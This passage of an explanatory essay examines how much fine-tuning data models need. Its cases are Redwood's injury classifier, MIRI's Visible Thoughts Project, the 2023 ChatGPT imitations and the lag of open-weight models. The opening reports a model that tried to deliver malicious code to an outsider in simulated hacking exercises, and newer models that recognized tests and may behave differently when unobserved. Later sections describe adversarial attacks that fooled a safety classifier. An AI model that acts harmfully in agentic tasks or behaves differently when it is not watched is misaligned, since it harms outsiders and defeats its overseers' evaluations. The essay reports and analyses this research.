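They also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, several times each for most models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in one run out of 300 (0.3 percent), and Claude Opus 5.5 in none of 300, a statistically insignificant difference. The 300 runs also repeated the same 100 exercises, so if failures depend mainly on the exercise, the upper bound on Opus 5.5's failure rate is closer to 3 percent than 1 percent. A larger sample wouldn't establish how often the newer Anthropic models fail outside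 tests, because they were much more likely to recognize the exercise as a test of their alignment and may behave differently when they don't.

Nobody has shown that too little training data caused Mythos 5's behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. They also suspect that training may have rewarded the model for reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They describe the evidence for this second idea as indirect, and they didn't know enough about Anthropic's training to test either one. If the training examples were mostly conversations, adding more conversations might have changed nothing. If other training was rewarding the model for finishing tasks by any means, more safety examples might have helped or might have been too weak to counteract it.

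### When testers underestimate a model

Brief fine-tuning can also lead testers to underestimate a model's dangerous abilities. A model that refuses or answers badly by default may still have such abilities, so testers sometimes fine-tune it to find out what someone determined to misuse it could get it to do. If they stop once its answers look plausible, they will report less ability than further training would bring out.

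The error could be large. Suppose accuracy on a dangerous skill followed the curve that Raghavendra and colleagues fitted to the smaller Llama 3 in school mathematics, which starts at 36 percent with 100 fine-tuning examples. Suppose also that a policy requires extra safeguards once a model solves half of the test problems. A tester who used 100 examples would conclude that the model didn't need the safeguards, but it would reach the threshold with a little over 1,000 examples, which a motivated attacker could probably collect.

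Stopping after too few passes can have the same effect, as the temporary losses in Ren and colleagues' model suggest. The format of the examples can also matter, so a tester who tries only one may miss a better one.

Jones and colleagues count fine-tuning among the searches that can miss a behavior, and a low score after fine-tuning should be read as cautiously as a red-teamer's failure to find an attack. The score is a lower limit on what the model can do. To argue that the true ability isn't much higher, testers need to train on several amounts of data and show that the score has stopped rising, preferably with more than one format and learning rate.

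A high score after extensive fine-tuning may reflect an ability the model already had or one it learned from the examples. The difference matters to a researcher who wants to know what the model learned in pretraining, but much less to a developer deciding whether to release the model's parameters, since an attacker with the same examples could teach the model the same thing.

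## Three cases: a safety classifier, a funded dataset and the chatbot imitations of 2023

In the early 2020s a research lab, a funder and much of the AI industry each had to judge how much a model had learned from fine-tuning, or how much data it would need. The three cases below are hand-picked, so they show how such judgments can go wrong but not how often. A shortage of training data explains less of each case than it may first appear to.

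### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, set out to build a system that would never introduce an injury to a person or animal when continuing a story. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the task, in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

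The team used one model to write the sentences and trained a second, a classifier, to estimate the probability that a sentence contained an injury. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the system threw the sentence away and drew another, up to 100 times.

The first version of the classifier trained on 166,210 short passages that people had labeled, about 10 percent of which described injuries. The team then tried adversarial training, in which people look for cases that a model gets wrong and add them to its training data. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of these to make another 12,514. Contractors produced 4,904 more with an editing tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The team removed an ordinary passage for every one it added, so all versions of the classifier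 trained on the same number of passages.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered sentences | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 0 to 7.0 | 0 to 5.6 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Average time for a contractor to find a miss, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
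| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Without a filter, about 2.4 percent of the sentences contained an injury. In its announcement, Redwood rounded the filtered rates to 0.003 percent before adversarial training and 0.002 percent after it. The first classifier had therefore already achieved nearly all of the improvement, though one early reader credited all of it to adversarial training. That classifier succeeded largely because of a very strict threshold, which rejected any sentence with an estimated injury probability above about 0.17 percent. Readers still liked the filtered sentences about as much as unfiltered ones.

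The two estimated rates differ, although both classifiers missed two injuries, because Ziegler and colleagues gave some prompts more weight than others:

failure rate = Σ w(x) × m(x) ÷ Σ w(x), where w(x) = 1 ÷ (share of continuations of x that the classifier accepts).

The sums run over the sentences that the classifier accepted, and m(x) is 1 if the sentence contained an injury and 0 otherwise. In a violent scene, the classifier might accept only one sentence in 20. The system then draws about 20 sentences before it keeps one, which gives the classifier many more chances to let an injury through. The prompt therefore counts 20 times.

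Each classifier had two misses, so the test could hardly have shown whether adversarial training helped on ordinary text. Detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 injuries per 100,000 would take about 1.6 million labeled sentences per classifier. Redwood put the cost of labeling 30,000 sentences at about $10,000, so the labeling would have cost roughly half a million dollars per classifier.

### From the announcement to the retrospective

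Redwood announced the results in 2022 as progress toward techniques that might substantially reduce the likelihood of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing some other goal. It had some encouraging evidence, since contractors needed twice as long to find a miss and the misses they found looked less serious. A researcher rated ten misses from each classifier without knowing which classifier had made them. The worst miss from the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst from the final one only implied that a character's father had died.

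Readers were less impressed by the doubling. One argued that several doublings might make a system safe, but that the first was probably the easiest. A member of the team agreed that much work remained, but guessed that finding a clear failure without tools would take at least several hours.

By August the lead author, Daniel Ziegler, was more subdued, calling the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (*Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*). The team had hoped to add several nines of reliability (going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds one), but adversarial training had not measurably improved reliability on ordinary text.

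Redwood then published an even harsher retrospective, acknowledging that failures still appeared in random samples and that adversarial training had neither reduced their rate nor eliminated the worst ones. The team regretted giving a misleading impression and described the tone of its announcement as "too positive". The claim that training had not reduced the failure rate is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, because the test was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

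Two follow-up checks supported the change of tone. In the first, the team examined how well the classifier had learned from the roughly 6,000 adversarial passages that people had written. It rated more than 99 percent of similar passages held out of training as less than 50 percent likely to contain an injury, although labelers had marked about two-thirds of them as injuries. This is compatible with the longer search times, because the classifier blocked any sentence it scored above 0.18 percent. It could therefore stop more attacks while still rating nearly all of them as probably harmless.

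In the second check, a researcher attacking the final classifier with the editing tool found an extreme failure in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave a 0.10 percent probability of injury to a passage in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The earlier guess of several hours without tools may still have been right, because the tool speeds up the search. But the mild failures that contractors had found were a poor indication of how severe the remaining ones could be.

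### Too little data, or the wrong data?

A shortage of data plausibly explains part of the limited gains. When a reader asked about them, a member of the team replied that 4,900 tool-assisted passages were not many for a model of that size. The team had also tried including the adversarial passages three to five times as often, which had almost no effect. That suggests more repetition wouldn't have helped, but it doesn't show what effect 50,000 new passages would have had.

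Redwood gave other explanations that are at least as convincing. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and Ziegler and colleagues thought many of its failures came from limited ability. One reader showed the exploding-eyes passage to GPT-3, which is several hundred times larger. GPT-3 identified the injury when asked to go through the text step by step, but not when asked directly. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the researcher had designed the passage to fool that particular classifier. A fair comparison would measure how long it takes to find a failure in each model.

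The examples were also the wrong kind. The team had told contractors to lower the classifier's score as much as possible while keeping an injury in the text, and the easiest way was to make the injury ambiguous. The classifier therefore trained on many borderline cases and few blatant ones, and more passages of the same kind might never have taught it to recognize injuries such as exploding eyes.

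The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting passages with its final tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognize signs of those tricks without getting better at recognizing injuries in general. With frequent updates, each trick would soon have stopped working, so contractors would have had to try something else.

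These tricks also count against the 2021 comment's description of an incompletely trained model that fails at random. If a few tactics work repeatedly, the failures have a pattern. Random testing barely revealed this pattern because ordinary fan fiction rarely contains passages that use these tactics.

Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of injury, which made the classifier's task very hard. He would have preferred to measure failures against a narrow definition and train against a wider one, leaving a margin of safety. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a computer could check, and never changed one thing at a time to find out which of its explanations were right. The team said the project did not show that adversarial training fails, since better choices in training might have changed the result.

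### MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project

A funder often has to decide how much data to buy before anyone has trained a model on any of it. MIRI faced this decision in November 2021 with the Visible Thoughts Project, the plan for annotated stories that prompted nostalgebraist's comment.

MIRI split its $1.2 million budget into two stages. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories, or "runs", and $1 million for a further 100. In each run, a player would type actions and a narrator would describe the results over about 1,000 steps. Each step would have about 300 words, mostly the narrator's thoughts, such as what a character knows or where the tension in the plot lies. A hundred such runs would total 30 million words, the amount MIRI guessed it would need, and would take about 20 years of skilled writing time.

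MIRI added that it might first test with fewer or shorter runs, and readers thought it should. One, whose question about smaller datasets nostalgebraist answered, suspected that a very large amount of data might be necessary. Another, who worked on open models, pointed out that language models of the time could process only 2,048 tokens at once, less than one percent of a run, and expected many varied short stories to teach a model more than a few long ones. MIRI replied that long runs were easier to write per step, but that it would happily pay for shorter ones in proportion. A third reader suggested a test that needed no writers, using math problems for which software can already print every step of the solution.

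MIRI could have used the first stage to get a rough learning curve by training one model on a single run, another on three and another on all ten. That would have cost up to $200,000 in prizes, before MIRI committed the remaining $1 million. MIRI wanted people to be able to change the story by changing the written thoughts, so the most useful test at each size would have been to edit the thoughts and count how often the story changed to match. Validation loss and impressions of the output would have been a poor basis for deciding whether to commit the rest of the money.

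The project fell far short of its 30-million-word target in its first months. In January 2022 MIRI announced the first partial run that met its standard, a run of 266 steps for which it paid $5,320. At 300 words a step, that is about 80,000 words, or roughly a quarter of one percent of the target. In March 2023 MIRI withdrew the $20,000 prizes and offered $10 a step for new runs.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced the closure. MIRI had hoped to build a new kind of dataset and to attract someone who could create an organization to produce it with little supervision. MIRI wrote that "neither hope played out" and that the field had since moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 would not necessarily be useful more than two years later.

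None of these reasons is that a model had trained on the stories and needed more, so the data gap doesn't explain why the project ended. The gap did make the plan risky from the beginning, since MIRI had chosen the dataset's size without a learning curve to support it.

### Visible reasoning from eight examples

While MIRI's writers were at work, researchers found a much cheaper way to get models to write out their reasoning. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put eight worked examples into the prompt of a model with 540 billion parameters, without training it further. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 18 to 57 percent, but small models gained little or nothing.

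This is strong evidence that behavior of this kind doesn't always need a lot of data. The large model had evidently acquired most of the skill in pretraining, and a few examples were enough to bring it out. If MIRI had wanted only a model that writes intermediate steps, 30 million words would have been far too many.

MIRI also wanted the written steps to reveal everything that influences the model's answer. Higher accuracy shows only that writing out the steps helps the model. Several of MIRI's readers had similarly worried that a model trained on the annotated stories might learn to produce plausible thoughts that had little to do with how it chose the next sentence. Eight examples can be enough to get a model to write out its reasoning, but that doesn't settle how much training it takes to make the reasoning a dependable guide to what the model will do.

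Later developers made visible reasoning common without a dataset like MIRI's. To train models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which does not require a person to write down each thought. Collecting more stories would not have led MIRI to this method.

### The chatbot imitations of 2023

In March 2023 the academic group behind LMSYS released Vicuna, a chatbot made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The training cost about $300. The developers said Vicuna had reached more than 90 percent of ChatGPT's quality.

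The figure came from 80 questions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 10, and Vicuna's total was 92 percent of ChatGPT's. Llama's total before any fine-tuning was 68 percent of ChatGPT's, even though it was barely usable as a chatbot, so a score of 92 percent did not mean that Vicuna could do 92 percent of what ChatGPT could. By GPT-4's grades, fine-tuning had closed three-quarters of the gap between Llama and ChatGPT. The developers called the evaluation non-scientific and warned that GPT-4 was poor at grading mathematics and code, but the 92 percent figure was repeated much more widely than these warnings.

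In May a research firm, SemiAnalysis, published a leaked memo by a Google researcher titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat in business is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. The researcher reproduced Vicuna's chart and argued that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He or she also recommended small, carefully chosen datasets over large ones. The memo was one employee's opinion, but many people took it as a sign that cheap fine-tuning had nearly erased the lead of the largest companies.

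Later that month, Gudibande and colleagues released their study of ChatGPT imitations. Crowd workers rated the imitations' answers highly, but their factual accuracy was no better than the base model's. Other test scores also suggest that open models were still far behind ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* combines four benchmarks into a score on which the best result of each period is 100. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 with up to 70 billion parameters, scored 39.9, compared with 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. By this measure, open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, 16 months after Vicuna, when the largest version of Llama 3.1 scored 86. Different benchmarks could give an earlier date, but one in the spring of 2023 is very unlikely.

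### How far behind open models are now

Since then, open-weight models, whose parameters are openly available, have come much closer to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in time by looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and the best closed model had since reached 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

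These lags depend on the date as well as the model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its parameters on November 4, and the lag then grew by one day for every day that passed without a stronger open release. The research group Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, which combines many benchmarks.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers may have tuned their models, deliberately or not, to the questions they could see, but the private benchmarks may also test different skills. For hacking and other cybersecurity skills, Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

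The developers of later open models started from far stronger base models rather than closing most of this gap through cheap imitation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the Llama model on which Vicuna was built took about 8 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI estimates that several leading open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 took 4 to 6 × 10^24, or about 50 to 75 times as many.

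Larger training runs are only part of the explanation, because developers also learned to get more out of each operation. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index and the original GPT-4 scores 126, although Kimi's training took only about a quarter as many operations. Imitation may also have contributed, since some developers of open models may have trained on the answers of closed ones. But a strong base model can make far better use of such answers than the first Llama could.

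The memo's conclusion has therefore held up better than its evidence. A lead of three to six months is not much of a moat, but competitors narrowed it mainly through expensive training runs and better methods, not $100 fine-tunes. The lead may also last. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull further ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users.

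The chatbot imitations made the most convincing early impression of the three cases, but the data gap explains little of that case, since training on more conversations did not make Gudibande and colleagues' models more accurate. If a developer had thought Vicuna was an undertrained ChatGPT and collected ten times as many conversations, the resulting chatbot would probably have been no more accurate.
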